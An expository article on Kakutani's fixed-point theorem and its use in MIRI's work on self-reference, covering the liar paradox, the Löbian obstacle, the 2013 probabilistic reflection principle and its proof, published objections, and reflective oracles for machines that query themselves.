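# The Kakutani fixed-point theorem in MIRI's work on self-reference

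## Kakutani's theorem and the problem of self-reference

The Kakutani fixed-point theorem is a result in mathematical analysis that Shizuo Kakutani published in 1941. It concerns set-valued maps (also called correspondences), which assign to each point a set of points instead of a single point. A fixed point of such a map is a point that belongs to the set assigned to it, and the theorem gives conditions under which at least one exists. Game theorists and economists use it to prove that equilibria exist.

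Researchers at or working with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, have also used an infinite-dimensional form of the theorem to prove results about objects that refer to themselves. In 2013 they proved that a probability assignment over the sentences of a formal language can be almost exactly right about itself. In 2015 they proved that there is an oracle that answers questions about machines which consult that same oracle. Self-reference had caused problems long before Kakutani's theorem was proved.

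### The liar sentence and Tarski's theorem

The sentence "This sentence is false" can be neither true nor false. In *Truth and Proof*, a 1969 article for *Scientific American*, the logician Alfred Tarski illustrated the paradox with a sentence printed in red on page 65 of the issue, whose whole content was that the red sentence on page 65 is false. Tarski required any adequate use of the word "true" to satisfy every equivalence of the form "'p' is true if and only if p". For example, "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. When p is the red sentence, the equivalence implies that the sentence is true if and only if it is false.

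A sentence of arithmetic can refer to itself indirectly if every formula is assigned a number, because statements about numbers can then double as statements about sentences. For any property F that the language can express, the diagonal lemma supplies a sentence G with G ⇔ F('G'), where 'G' stands for the number of G. To construct G, let d(n) be the number of the sentence that results from writing n into the blank of formula number n, where that formula has one blank. A machine could compute d, so arithmetic can define it. The formula "d(__) has property F" has some number k, and writing k into its blank gives the sentence G, "d(k) has property F". By the definition of d, d(k) is the number of G, so G is equivalent to F('G').

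Suppose the language also had a formula True that satisfied all of Tarski's equivalences. The lemma, applied to the property of not being true, gives a sentence G such that G ⇔ ¬True('G'). This contradicts Tarski's equivalence for G, which is True('G') ⇔ G, so no language rich enough for arithmetic can define truth for its own sentences. Arithmetic can define provability, as Tarski explained, because whether a list of formulas is a proof depends only on their shapes, which arithmetic can describe. The provable sentences and the true sentences therefore form different sets, and since every provable sentence of arithmetic is true, some true sentences have no proof.

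Tarski's remedy was to define truth for one language inside a richer language, called a metalanguage. Other logicians let the liar sentence be neither true nor false. Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, whose work MIRI announced in 2013 in *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper*, found the second remedy unsatisfying because it leaves a great many ordinary properties undefined along with the paradoxes, and the language has no predicate for picking out the undefined cases. They assigned probabilities to sentences instead.

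### The Löbian obstacle

MIRI became interested in this area of logic through a question about AI systems that build other AI systems. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares explain the motive in a paper that MIRI announced in *New report* (2015). They argue that agents able to improve themselves might far surpass human intelligence, so the first agent's reasoning about its later versions has to be reliable.

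Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove, in some mathematical theory T, that the action is safe. It considers building a successor that will follow the same rule with the same T. The successor may be cleverer, so the agent cannot check its future actions one by one. It needs a general guarantee that any action T proves safe is safe. Löb's theorem is an obstacle to proving this in T. A theory containing arithmetic can prove "if φ is provable in this theory, then φ" only if it also proves φ. A theory that proved this statement for every φ would therefore prove 0 = 1.

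Yudkowsky (2013) wrote in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* that a mathematical system can prove the soundness only of weaker systems. If agents design their successors in the most obvious way, each agent can approve only a successor with a weaker theory than its own, so mathematical strength drops with every generation. This problem is called the Löbian obstacle. It threatens what LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls "tiling", in which an agent makes similar or slightly better versions of itself, and those do the same.

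Christiano hoped that a system might assign sensible probabilities where it could not supply proofs. Yudkowsky was cautious about how much the result had achieved. Nobody had yet worked out whether it would let an agent trust a successor, and the proof gave no method of computing the probabilities. Later work mostly avoided the Löbian obstacle by other means. According to *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, known constructions avoid both the obstacle and the opposite failure, the procrastination paradox, in which an agent is willing to put off achieving its goal forever. Concerns about an agent's trust in itself remained. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle does not apply to agents who reason probabilistically, and they sketch tiling results for agents that maximize expected utility. The Löbian obstacle explains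 why MIRI looked for the 2013 theorem, but it is a poor guide to what the theorem does.

### A sentence about its own probability

Yudkowsky's post contains a probabilistic cousin of the liar: "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." In the first person it becomes "my probability is below 0.3". Two notations keep the matter straight. ℙ(φ) is the probability actually assigned to a sentence φ, and P('φ') is the symbol inside the formal language that is meant to denote it. The diagonal lemma then supplies a sentence G with

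G ⇔ P('G') < 0.3.

Assigning G a probability of 29% makes G true, so the probability should have been 1, while assigning it 30% or more makes G false, so the probability should have been 0.

The phrase "fixed point" has two senses here. Logicians sometimes call the diagonal lemma the fixed-point lemma, because the sentence G it produces is equivalent to a statement about G. The lemma produces such a sentence for every property the language can express, even if no truth value or probability suits it. Kakutani's theorem is used to show that a suitable value exists, meaning a number x for ℙ(G) that belongs to the set of values permitted when the probability is x. If true and false are the only values available, the liar sentence has a fixed point in the logicians' sense but not in Kakutani's.

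Let S be a non-empty, compact, convex subset of a Euclidean space. Let f be a set-valued map with a closed graph that assigns to each x in S a non-empty, convex subset f(x) of S. Then, by Kakutani's theorem, some x in S satisfies x ∈ f(x).

A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. A subset of Euclidean space is compact if it is closed and bounded, so every sequence in it has a subsequence that converges to a point in the set. A set-valued function has a closed graph if, whenever inputs converge and outputs chosen from their sets also converge, the limiting output belongs to the set of the limiting input. Kakutani (1941), in *A Generalization of Brouwer's Fixed Point Theorem*, called this property upper semi-continuity. He proved the theorem first for simplices (segments, triangles, tetrahedra and their higher-dimensional relatives) and then for any bounded,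 closed, convex set.

For G, the domain is the interval [0,1] of possible probabilities. The map sends every x below 0.3 to {1} and every x above 0.3 to {0}. None of these x is a fixed point, so the map has a fixed point only if it sends 0.3 to a set that contains 0.3.

Read literally, G is false when its probability is exactly 0.3, so f(0.3) = {0}. That set is convex, but the graph is no longer closed, because the inputs 0.2, 0.29, 0.299, ... converge to 0.3 and all have the output 1, but 1 is not in {0}. There is no fixed point, since 0.3 is not in {0} either. Adding the missing limit gives f(0.3) = {0, 1}. This closes the graph, but the set is not convex because it contains nothing between 0 and 1, so 0.3 is still not a fixed point. Including everything between 0 and 1 gives f(0.3) = [0, 1]. All the hypotheses of Kakutani's theorem then hold, and 0.3 is the only fixed point.

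Enlarging the set can be interpreted as leaving the reasoner slightly uncertain about its own probabilities. On Yudkowsky's account, a reasoner with this assignment is certain that its probability for G lies between 0.2999 and 0.30001, but uncertain which side of 0.3 it falls on. It gives about 30% to "a tiny bit under" and 70% to "a tiny bit over". G is true if the probability is under 0.3, so G gets probability 0.3, as it should. The convex combination 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 expresses this division of belief. The reasoner can never be certain of the exact figure, a limitation that the 2013 reflection principle builds in for every sentence.

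The conditions on the domain matter too. On the half-open interval (0,1], the map that sends x to {x/2} meets every other condition but has no fixed point, because the only candidate, 0, is not in the interval. On the unbounded half-line from 0 upwards, x ↦ {x + 1} has no fixed point either. For the liar sentence, the domain is the pair of truth values 0 and 1, which is compact but not convex, and the map has no fixed point because it swaps the two values.

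### From Brouwer to Kakutani, and on to Nash

Kakutani set out to generalize Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which guarantees that a continuous single-valued function from a compact convex set to itself maps at least one point to itself. On [0,1], this means that a continuous curve from the left edge of a square to the right edge must meet the diagonal. Kakutani remarked that his theorem reduces to Brouwer's when every set f(x) contains a single point, since a closed graph then amounts to continuity. Brouwer's theorem does not apply directly to the map for G, because the map jumps from 1 to 0 at 0.3 and no single value there makes it continuous.

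Kakutani's proof relies on Brouwer's theorem. He cut the simplex into small pieces, picked one point from the set f(x) at each corner x of each piece, and interpolated linearly in between. The interpolated function is continuous, so it has a fixed point by Brouwer's theorem. Finer and finer cuts give a sequence of such points, and some subsequence converges because the simplex is compact.

For G, cutting [0,1] into quarters gives output 1 at the corner 0.25 and output 0 at the corner 0.5, and the line between these two points meets the diagonal at 0.4. The crossing is at 1/3 with eighths, 5/17 ≈ 0.294 with sixteenths, and 10/33 ≈ 0.303 with thirty-seconds, and the crossings converge to 0.3 as the cuts get finer. None of these cuts puts a corner at 0.3, so the crossings don't depend on which set the map assigns there. That set matters only in the last step. Each crossing is a weighted average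 of outputs at nearby corners. The limits of those outputs belong to f(0.3) because the graph is closed, and their average does too because f(0.3) is convex. The closed-graph step fails if f(0.3) is {0}, and the convexity step fails if it is {0, 1}.

Kakutani had games and economics in mind. His paper proves two theorems of John von Neumann more simply than von Neumann did, including the minimax theorem for two-person zero-sum games. The best-known application came nine years later in Nash's *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games* (1950), which considers games where each player may use a mixed strategy, meaning they randomize over a finite list of options. Nash's map sends each combination of strategies to the set of combinations in which every player makes a best reply to the others. These sets are convex, and the map's graph is closed because payoffs vary continuously with the probabilities.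 A fixed point is a Nash equilibrium, a combination in which nobody gains by changing only their own strategy. Nash thanked David Gale for suggesting Kakutani's theorem as a way to simplify the proof.

Best replies in a game jump much as the map for G does. Suppose two players each show a coin, and the first wins if the coins match. If the second player shows heads with probability below 1/2, the first should always show tails. If the probability is above 1/2, the first should always show heads. At 1/2 every mixture of heads and tails does equally well, so the set of best replies is the whole interval [0,1]. The first player's indifference thus supplies the segment that had to be added by hand for G. The reflective oracles of 2015 have this segment because they are allowed to answer at random.

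### Infinitely many sentences at once

A single sentence needs only one probability, but a formal language has infinitely many sentences, and they can refer to one another, so their probabilities cannot always be settled separately. For example, suppose A holds if and only if the probability of B is below 0.3, and B holds if and only if the probability of A is above 0.6. The domain is now the square of possible probability pairs, and the only fixed point gives A probability 0.6 and B probability 0.3. An assignment to every sentence of the language is a point with infinitely many coordinates, but Kakutani's theorem is stated for Euclidean spaces, which have only finitely many dimensions.

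Ky Fan and Irving Glicksberg each published the necessary extension in 1952. Glicksberg's *A Further Generalization of the Kakutani Fixed Point Theorem* (1952) keeps the conditions on the domain, the values and the graph, but allows the surrounding space to be any locally convex Hausdorff linear topological space. In a linear space points can be added and scaled, in a Hausdorff space a sequence has at most one limit, and in a locally convex space the small neighbourhoods of zero can be chosen to be convex. Glicksberg's own purpose was to prove that equilibria exist in games with infinitely many pure strategies and continuous payoffs.

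The proof reduces the problem to Kakutani's finite-dimensional theorem. It first fixes a small convex neighbourhood of zero as a tolerance. Because the domain is compact, it contains finitely many points such that every point of the domain is within tolerance of one of them. The convex hull of these points is finite-dimensional. The proof then enlarges each f(x) by the tolerance and keeps the part inside the hull. Kakutani's theorem applies to the resulting map and gives a point within tolerance of its own image under f. As the tolerance shrinks to zero, these approximate fixed points accumulate at some point of the domain by compactness, and because f has a closed graph, that point is an exact fixed point of f.

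Kakutani's theorem requires a compact domain, and in infinitely many dimensions a closed and bounded set need not be compact. List the sentences in order, and let the nth assignment give probability 1 to the nth sentence and 0 to all the others. These assignments are not logically coherent, but they are points in the product of unit intervals. If the distance between two assignments is their largest disagreement on any sentence, every pair is at distance 1, so no subsequence converges. The product topology requires only that the probability of each sentence converge separately, so in that topology the same sequence converges to the assignment that is 0 everywhere.

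Tychonoff's theorem states that any product of compact spaces is compact in the product topology. If the sentences of the language can be listed, a direct argument shows that the space of probability assignments is compact. Any sequence of assignments has a subsequence along which the probability of the first sentence converges, because [0,1] is compact. That subsequence has a further subsequence along which the probability of the second sentence also converges, and so on. The diagonal sequence takes the first term of the first subsequence, the second term of the second, and so on, and every sentence's probability converges along it. Soares (2013), in *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"*, uses Tychonoff's theorem at this point in retelling the MIRI proof, whose domain is a closed, convex set of probability assignments inside the infinite product.

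## A probability assignment that describes itself

Christiano brought the idea to a workshop that MIRI ran from 11 to 18 November 2012, hoping that a fixed-point theorem would yield probabilities that describe themselves consistently. MIRI (2013) listed only four participants, the same four who later wrote *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*. Yudkowsky recalled in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* that they spent the week proving that version after version failed, and that they reached one that looked as if it might work only on the day after the workshop was scheduled to end. Their draft paper appeared in March 2013, and Christiano lectured on the approach at Harvard that October (MIRI, *Probabilistic Metamathematics and the Definability of Truth*, 2013).

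### Coherent distributions

The construction starts with a language L that can express arithmetic and has names for the rational numbers, and a consistent theory T in L, such as Peano arithmetic or the set theory ZFC. Adding the symbol P gives a larger language L′, whose sentences can refer to the probabilities of sentences of L′, including their own.

A coherent distribution assigns probabilities to sentences according to some probability measure over complete consistent theories. A complete theory contains either φ or its negation for every sentence φ, so it works like a full description of a possible world. The probability of φ is the measure of the set of theories that contain φ.

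Coherence can also be defined using only sentences. Tautologies get probability 1, contradictions get 0, and ℙ(φ) = ℙ(φ ∧ ψ) + ℙ(φ ∧ ¬ψ) for all φ and ψ. Readers of Soares's walkthrough noticed that these conditions, as printed in the draft, do not obviously imply that "φ and ψ" has the same probability as "ψ and φ", so the definition should also require logically equivalent sentences to have equal probabilities.

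The measure can be recovered from the probabilities by a procedure that goes through the sentences in order and builds a theory at random. If the theory so far neither proves nor disproves a sentence, the procedure adds either the sentence, with its probability conditional on the theory so far, or its negation, with the remaining probability. Suppose ℙ gives 0.6 to A, 0.3 to "A and B" and 0.1 to "B but not A". The procedure adds A with probability 0.6. It then adds B with probability 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 if it added A, and with probability 0.1/0.4 = 0.25 if it did not. B ends up in the theory with probability 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.4, which is ℙ(B).

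### The reflection principle

Call ℙ certain of a sentence when ℙ gives it probability 1. A coherent ℙ can be certain of φ and also certain that P('φ') = 0, because nothing so far connects the symbol P to ℙ. The obvious way to connect them is to require, for every sentence φ of L′ and all rationals a and b, that

a < ℙ(φ) < b if and only if ℙ(a < P('φ') < b) = 1.

No coherent ℙ meets this requirement. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence G ⇔ P('G') < 1, so G is equivalent to the claim that its own probability is below 1. If ℙ(G) < 1, the requirement forces ℙ to assign probability 1 to P('G') < 1, and therefore to G, which is a contradiction. If ℙ(G) = 1, ℙ also assigns probability 1 to P('G') < 1, and the requirement read from right to left gives ℙ(G) < 1, again a contradiction.

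Christiano and colleagues kept only one direction. Their reflection principle is that

if a < ℙ(φ) < b, then ℙ(a < P('φ') < b) = 1.

This still rules out every value of ℙ(G) below 1, but it allows 1. ℙ then assigns probability 1 to the false claim that P('G') is below 1. The error is very small, since for every rational number below 1, such as 0.99 or 0.999, ℙ also assigns probability 1 to the claim that P('G') exceeds that number.

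One reader of Yudkowsky's post suspected that a one-way principle placed no real constraint on ℙ, and asked whether ℙ could satisfy it by assigning probability 1 to every statement about probabilities. Coherence rules this out, because P('φ') cannot lie in two disjoint intervals. One of the paper's authors replied that a partial converse follows: if ℙ(a ≤ P('φ') ≤ b) > 0, then a ≤ ℙ(φ) ≤ b. For example, if ℙ(φ) is 0.7, then ℙ assigns probability 1 to the claim that P('φ') is above 0.6, and so assigns probability 0 to the claim that P('φ') lies between 0 and 0.6.

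### The proof

Let D be the set of coherent distributions over L′ that give probability 1 to every axiom of T. The map f sends each Q in D to the set of all R in D such that R(a < P('φ') < b) = 1 whenever a < Q(φ) < b. In other words, R assigns probability 1 to every true statement that places one of Q's probabilities in an open interval. A distribution ℙ in D is a fixed point of f, meaning that it belongs to f(ℙ), exactly when it satisfies the reflection principle.

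Each condition for membership in D is an equation involving finitely many probabilities, so it still holds in the limit. D is therefore a closed subset of a compact product of intervals, which makes it compact. D is also convex, because a weighted average of two measures over theories is another such measure, and if both assign probability 1 to an axiom of T, so does the average.

To show that f(Q) is not empty, we start with a model of T (a structure in which all of T's axioms are true) and interpret the symbol P as Q, so that P('φ') has the value Q(φ). T does not mention P, so its axioms remain true. We then define R to assign 1 to every sentence of L′ that is true in the model and 0 to every false one. R is coherent and assigns probability 1 to every open-interval fact about Q. If some value of Q is missing from the model, the compactness theorem of logic gives another model in which all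 the interval facts hold, because any finite collection of them holds for suitable rational values.

This step is not circular, because R has to describe Q correctly, not itself. If Q assigns probability 0.2 to the sentence "my probability is below 0.3", the sentence is true in the model, so R assigns it probability 1.

Like D, the set f(Q) is convex because if two distributions are certain of the same interval facts, so is any average of them. Distributions that are right about themselves do not form a convex set, which led a reader to doubt the paper's convexity claim. Suppose one such distribution gives an undecided sentence probability 0.2 and another gives it 0.8. Their even mixture gives it 0.5, but is certain that P's value for the sentence is close to 0.2 or close to 0.8. This problem does not arise in the proof because all the members of f(Q) describe the same Q.

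To show that the graph of f is closed, suppose Q₁, Q₂, ... converge to Q, each Rₙ belongs to f(Qₙ), and the Rₙ converge to R. Let a < Q(φ) < b. Since Qₙ(φ) converges to Q(φ) and the interval (a, b) is open, Qₙ(φ) lies in it for all large enough n. For these n, Rₙ gives probability 1 to a < P('φ') < b, so the limit R does too. Hence R belongs to f(Q). Sequences are enough because L′ has countably many sentences. The Fan–Glicksberg version of Kakutani's theorem now gives a fixed point of f.

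This last step fails with closed intervals. Let Qₙ(φ) be 0.3 + 1/n, and let Rₙ come from a model that interprets P as Qₙ. Every Rₙ gives probability 0 to P('φ') ≤ 0.3, so any limit R does too. But Qₙ(φ) converges to 0.3, which lies in [0, 0.3], so R would have to give P('φ') ≤ 0.3 probability 1 to belong to f(Q).

A different proof would not help, because a closed-interval principle leads to a contradiction. Under it, the sentence "my probability is below 0.3" could still only have probability 0.3. Since 0.3 lies in both the interval from 0 to 0.3 and the interval from 0.3 to 1, ℙ would be certain that the sentence's probability was exactly 0.3. The sentence would then be false, so its probability would have to be 0 instead of 0.3. When a reader asked about closed intervals, one of the authors replied that the group had tried them a fair bit without success.

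### Liars, truth-tellers and Löb's sentence

For the 0.3 sentence G, the map f reproduces the jump from 1 to 0 described earlier. If Q(G) is exactly 0.3, a distribution R in f(Q) only has to assign probability 1 to P('G') lying in every open interval around 0.3. Some complete theories put P('G') just under 0.3, making G true, and others put it at 0.3 or just over, making G false. R can divide its weight between them in any proportion, so R(G) can be any number from 0 to 1. Using open intervals therefore produces the segment that earlier had to be added by hand. At the fixed point, ℙ(G) is 0.3 and ℙ assigns probability 0.3 to P('G') being just under 0.3, which is the divided belief that Yudkowsky described.

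The principle less tightly constrains the probability of a truth-teller, a sentence like "my probability is above 0.3". *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic*, a 2014 blog post, concludes that this sentence can only have probability 0, 0.3 or 1, and that there is no obvious way to narrow the choice further.

The same post explains why Löb's theorem does not undermine the construction. The theorem's proof resembles a joke argument that uses the sentence "If this sentence is true, Santa Claus exists" to prove that Santa Claus exists. In the probabilistic version, θ is any sentence and L is equivalent to "if P('L') > 0, then P('θ') = 1". Suppose ℙ(L) > 0. Then ℙ assigns probability 1 to P('L') > 0, so it assigns positive probability to P('θ') = 1, and by the partial converse ℙ(θ) = 1.

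This argument shows that if ℙ(L) > 0, then ℙ(θ) = 1, which is what L asserts, with ℙ in place of P. At this point in Löb's argument, one would conclude that L holds and derive θ. That doesn't work here because the reflection principle guarantees probability 1 only for open conditions that hold of ℙ's values, and L is a closed condition. If ℙ(θ) < 1, then ℙ(L) = 0.

### Objections to the theorem

The paper drew its most detailed criticism in the comments under Yudkowsky's post, where its authors answered many of the points. One reader observed that P must take non-standard values. Let G be equivalent to P('G') = 0. If ℙ(G) were positive, ℙ would assign probability 1 to P('G') > 0, and so probability 0 to G, a contradiction. Hence ℙ(G) = 0, and ℙ assigns probability 1 to P('G') ≠ 0. But ℙ also assigns probability 1 to P('G') < 1/n for every ordinary positive whole number n. In the theories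 to which ℙ gives weight, P('G') must therefore be an infinitesimal, a nonzero number closer to 0 than any ordinary fraction. An author agreed and said that the paper mentions this. A commenter suggested reading ℙ(φ) as the ordinary real number infinitesimally close to P('φ').

Campbell-Moore's *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* (2015) describes a drawback of these infinitesimals in terms of the Gaifman condition. The condition requires the probability that some number has a property to be the limit, as n grows, of the probabilities that one of the numbers 0 to n has it. Christiano and colleagues' construction badly fails this condition. For the sentence G just described, ℙ is certain that P('G') differs from 0 by more than 1/n for some n, yet it gives that claim probability 0 for each particular n.

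The proof would have failed if the definition of D had included the condition, because limits do not preserve the condition. For some property that T leaves open, suppose each Qₖ assigns probability 1 to k being the only number with that property. Each Qₖ satisfies the condition for that property, but their limit assigns probability 1 to some number having the property and probability 0 to each particular number having it.

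A self-describing ℙ also cannot assign all its probability to one possible world. Suppose ℙ(H) = 0.6, and let K be equivalent to "H, and P('K') < 0.3". If ℙ(K) were below 0.3, K would be as probable as H, which is 0.6. If ℙ(K) were above 0.3, K would be false and have probability 0. So ℙ(K) = 0.3, and K splits H into two equally probable cases. A commenter sketched a similar argument that every complete theory has probability 0, because this splitting can be repeated indefinitely.

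A more damaging limitation is that ℙ assigns probability 1 to each open-interval fact about itself but, according to one of the paper's authors, probability 0 to the general claim, expressible in L′, that whenever P('φ') lies strictly between a and b, P assigns probability 1 to the sentence stating this. The sentence G, "my probability is below 1", shows why, provided that P assigns equivalent sentences equal values. ℙ assigns probability 1 to P('G') < 1. If the general claim also held, P would assign probability 1 to the sentence "P('G') < 1". That sentence is equivalent to G, so P('G') would be 1, contradicting P('G') < 1.

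*Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence*, a later post on the Alignment Forum, proves that a coherent ℙ satisfying the reflection principle must assign probability 0 to the claim that both ℙ is coherent and an "inner" reflection principle, stated within the language, holds. An agent that wants to approve a successor needs a general guarantee of this sort, so much of the Löbian obstacle remains. Soares reported that nobody yet knew whether some weaker principle could capture the interesting behaviour and be both true of ℙ and asserted by it.

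Another critic suspected that the theorem might still rely on a hidden metalanguage, as in Tarski's hierarchy, because it does not show that ℙ is definable in the language. The same reader noticed that the theorem as first stated was trivial, because it required P to be right only about sentences of L, none of which contain P. One could pick any complete theory that extends T, give its sentences probability 1 and all others 0, and interpret P to match. An author traced the problem to a missing prime mark. The statement should have covered the sentences of L′, as the proof did. With that correction, the assignment of zeros and ones fails on the sentence "my probability is below 0.5", because a probability of 0 would require the sentence to have probability 1, and a probability of 1 would require it to have probability 0.

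That correction removes the triviality, but the point about definability still holds. ℙ is a function described from outside L′, and P is a symbol that matches it to within an infinitesimal. MIRI called the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem, which is fair if the loophole is understood to allow a symbol of this kind, not a definition. Later work looked for versions of ℙ that are definable or limit-computable.

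Another objection was that the theorem did not allow the axioms of T to mention P. In ZFC, for instance, one can normally form the subset of a given set whose members satisfy any condition, but the theorem did not cover conditions containing P. The restriction exists because the non-emptiness step requires that P can be interpreted as any Q. The critic pointed out that the axioms with such conditions stay true in a standard model of ZFC however P is interpreted, and proposed allowing any T that is consistent with the interval facts about every coherent Q. An author agreed that this looked like it would work.

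Stronger axioms would still be a problem. The workshop's participants had also hoped for a set theory in which every condition defines a set. In that theory, the set of all sets that are not members of themselves would have to belong to itself with probability exactly 1/2, and most distributions Q are inconsistent with such an axiom.

### Ranges of probability and degrees of truth

Campbell-Moore argues against avoiding these problems by banning sentences about their own probability, because the ban would exclude too much. Suppose Smith, a candidate for prime minister, says that he has little confidence in anything the next prime minister says today. If Smith wins, he has unknowingly talked about his confidence in his own remark. Her alternative extends Saul Kripke's theory of truth, in which sentences get truth values in stages and the liar sentence never gets one. Some sentences then have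 a range of probabilities instead of a single one. For "my probability is below 1/2", the range can be the whole interval from 0 to 1.

She also reformulates introspection, the principle that a reasoner is certain of its own probabilities. In her version, if it is *true* that φ has probability at least a, then the sentence expressing this has probability 1. Paradoxical sentences do not trigger the principle, because neither they nor their negations are true in the theory. Her semantics can satisfy a suitable version of the Gaifman condition, which the 2013 construction cannot, but it does not assign every sentence a single probability.

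A different tradition keeps exact values and treats them as degrees of truth. In continuum-valued Łukasiewicz logic, every sentence has a truth value between 0 and 1, the negation of a sentence with value v has value 1 − v, and "φ is true" has the same value as φ. The liar satisfies v = 1 − v, so its value is 1/2. The logic's basic connectives are continuous functions of the values, so by Brouwer's theorem any finite set of quantifier-free sentences has a consistent assignment of values. Because of this continuity, the logic cannot express "my value is exactly 0" or a jump like the one at 0.3.

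The theory fails when quantifiers are added. In 1994 Greg Restall considered a sentence R₀ which asserts that at least one of the sentences R₁, R₂, ... is false, where Rₙ is the conjunction of n copies of R₀. In the form of conjunction he used, if a sentence has value 1 − ε, each extra copy lowers the conjunction's value by ε until it reaches 0. If R₀ has value 0.9, two copies have value 0.8 and ten have value 0. It is then completely true that some Rₙ is false, so R₀ should have value 1. But if R₀ has value 1, so does every Rₙ, and R₀ should have value 0.

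The infinite-dimensional fixed-point theorems do not help, because the value of "every Rₙ holds" is the greatest lower bound of infinitely many values, which is not continuous in the product topology. For example, as n grows, the assignments that give 0 to the nth sentence and 1 to all the others converge to the assignment that gives 1 to every sentence, but the greatest lower bound is 0 for every n and 1 at the limit. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem because coherence does not require the probability of a quantified sentence to equal a limit over its instances, which is also why their ℙ can violate the Gaifman condition.

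The philosopher Hartry Field regarded the Łukasiewicz theory as in some ways the most successful he had considered, but gave it up because of Restall's result. *Infinitesimally False*, an essay co-written by Demski, argues that he should have added more truth values instead of giving up so soon. Let values be hyperreal numbers, which include infinitesimals. Let quantifiers range over N cases, where N is larger than every ordinary whole number. If R₀ has value 1 − ε, the lowest of the Rₙ has value 1 − Nε, so R₀ must have value Nε. Solving 1 − ε = Nε gives ε = 1/(N + 1), so R₀ is infinitesimally less than true.

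This blocks Restall's argument but does not prove the new theory consistent. The essay also raises the concern that limiting quantifiers to N cases may limit the theory to N numbers, fewer than Peano arithmetic needs. The result could then be an endless series of theories, each able to define truth only for smaller ones, much like Tarski's hierarchy.

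## Oracles that answer questions about their own users

In the coin-matching game described earlier, called Matching Pennies, the first player wants the coins to match and the second wants them to differ. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) considers the case where both players are computer programs with unlimited computing power and each has the other's source code. Kleene's recursion theorem, the diagonal lemma's counterpart for programs, guarantees that two such programs exist.

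The programs are deterministic, so each definitely chooses either heads or tails. Suppose the first chooses heads. If the second can predict this, it chooses tails. If the first can predict that, it also chooses tails, which contradicts the assumption. Starting from tails leads to the same contradiction. The programs also cannot predict each other by running each other's code, because the first would simulate the second simulating the first, and neither would ever finish. The game theorist Ken Binmore observed in 1987 that a universal machine can predict its opponents perfectly, but not while also playing against them.

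A halting oracle is a hypothetical device that tells whether any ordinary program eventually stops. A player with one can predict an ordinary program, but it does not help the player predict an opponent that also has the oracle, because a halting oracle cannot in general answer questions about machines that use it.

In classical game theory, the solution to Matching Pennies is for each player to show heads with probability 1/2. But the theory treats players as special objects that the description of a game has to list. Fallenstein and colleagues wanted players to be ordinary parts of the world, like rocks or clouds, that other players can reason about in the same way as everything else.

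### From sentences to machines

*Topological truth predicates* (Fallenstein, 2014) introduced the first version of the idea. It added a symbol θ to the language of set theory, for a function that takes two sentences φ and ψ and returns a number from 0 to 1. If φ and ψ cannot both be true, θ('φ', 'ψ') should be 0 when φ is true, 1 when ψ is true, and any number from 0 to 1 when neither is. An agent choosing between actions a and b could let φ be "a has strictly higher expected utility than b" and ψ be "b has strictly higher expected utility than a". Taking action b with probability θ('φ', 'ψ') would then always maximize expected utility.

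Since the sentences can mention θ, this requirement could contradict itself. Fallenstein therefore imposed it only when the functions θ that make φ true form an open set, and likewise for ψ. A set is open if no point in it is a limit of points outside it. For example, let φ be equivalent to θ('φ', 'ψ') > 1/2 and ψ to θ('φ', 'ψ') < 1/2. A value above 1/2 makes φ true, which requires the value to be 0, and a value below 1/2 makes ψ true, which requires it to be 1. The value must therefore be exactly 1/2, where neither sentence is true and the requirement is not violated. If ψ were instead the negation of φ, it would be true whenever the value was at most 1/2, and no value would work. The requirement does not apply to that pair, because the functions θ that make ψ true do not form an open set.

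Fallenstein used the infinite-dimensional form of Kakutani's theorem to prove that a suitable θ exists, and named Christiano's reflection principle and the mixed strategies of game theory as inspirations. The proof also assumed a strongly inaccessible cardinal, an infinite set so large that ZFC cannot prove it exists. Christiano commented that few people could follow the idea in this form, and proposed an oracle for Turing machines instead. He had discussed such an oracle with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in March 2013 and worked it out with Jessica Taylor that April. His oracle returned an approximate probability, while the later ones answer yes or no. The joint paper was out by the end of April 2015, when it appeared in MIRI's *New papers on reflective oracles and agents* (2015).

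### What the oracle has to get right

A probabilistic oracle machine is a Turing machine that can flip coins and put yes-or-no questions to an oracle whose answers may be random. A question is a pair (M, p), where M is such a machine and p is a rational number from 0 to 1. Suppose for now that M is certain to halt and to output 0 or 1. Write eval(M) for the probability that M outputs 1 when it uses the oracle O, and query(M, p) for the probability that O answers 1 to the question (M, p). The oracle is reflective if, for every such question,

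- query(M, p) = 1 whenever eval(M) > p, and
- query(M, p) = 0 whenever eval(M) < p.

If eval(M) equals p, the oracle may answer 0 or 1 at random, with any probabilities. An answer of 1 therefore means that eval(M) is at least p, and an answer of 0 means that it is at most p.

Separate calls to the oracle give independent answers, even to the same question. Otherwise, a player in Matching Pennies could ask the same question as its opponent, get the same answer, and know the opponent's move in advance.

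The machine version of the liar sentence is the machine M that outputs 1 − O(M, 0.5). M queries the oracle on whether M outputs 1 with probability above 0.5, then outputs the opposite of the answer, so eval(M) = 1 − query(M, 0.5). If eval(M) were above 0.5, the oracle would always answer 1 and M would never output 1. If it were below 0.5, the oracle would always answer 0 and M would always output 1. Both cases are contradictory, so eval(M) = 0.5 and therefore query(M, 0.5) = 0.5.

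The two numbers need not be equal. Let M ask about (M, 0.6), then output 1 with probability 0.7 if the answer is 0 and with probability 0.2 if the answer is 1. Writing q for query(M, 0.6), we get

eval(M) = 0.7(1 − q) + 0.2q = 0.7 − 0.5q.

If eval(M) were above 0.6, q would be 1 and eval(M) would be 0.2. If it were below 0.6, q would be 0 and eval(M) would be 0.7. Both cases are contradictory, so eval(M) = 0.6, which gives q = 0.2. The oracle may randomize at the threshold, but M's construction determines how often it must answer 1. If M's query used 0.8 instead, the oracle would answer 0 every time, because M cannot output 1 with probability above 0.7.

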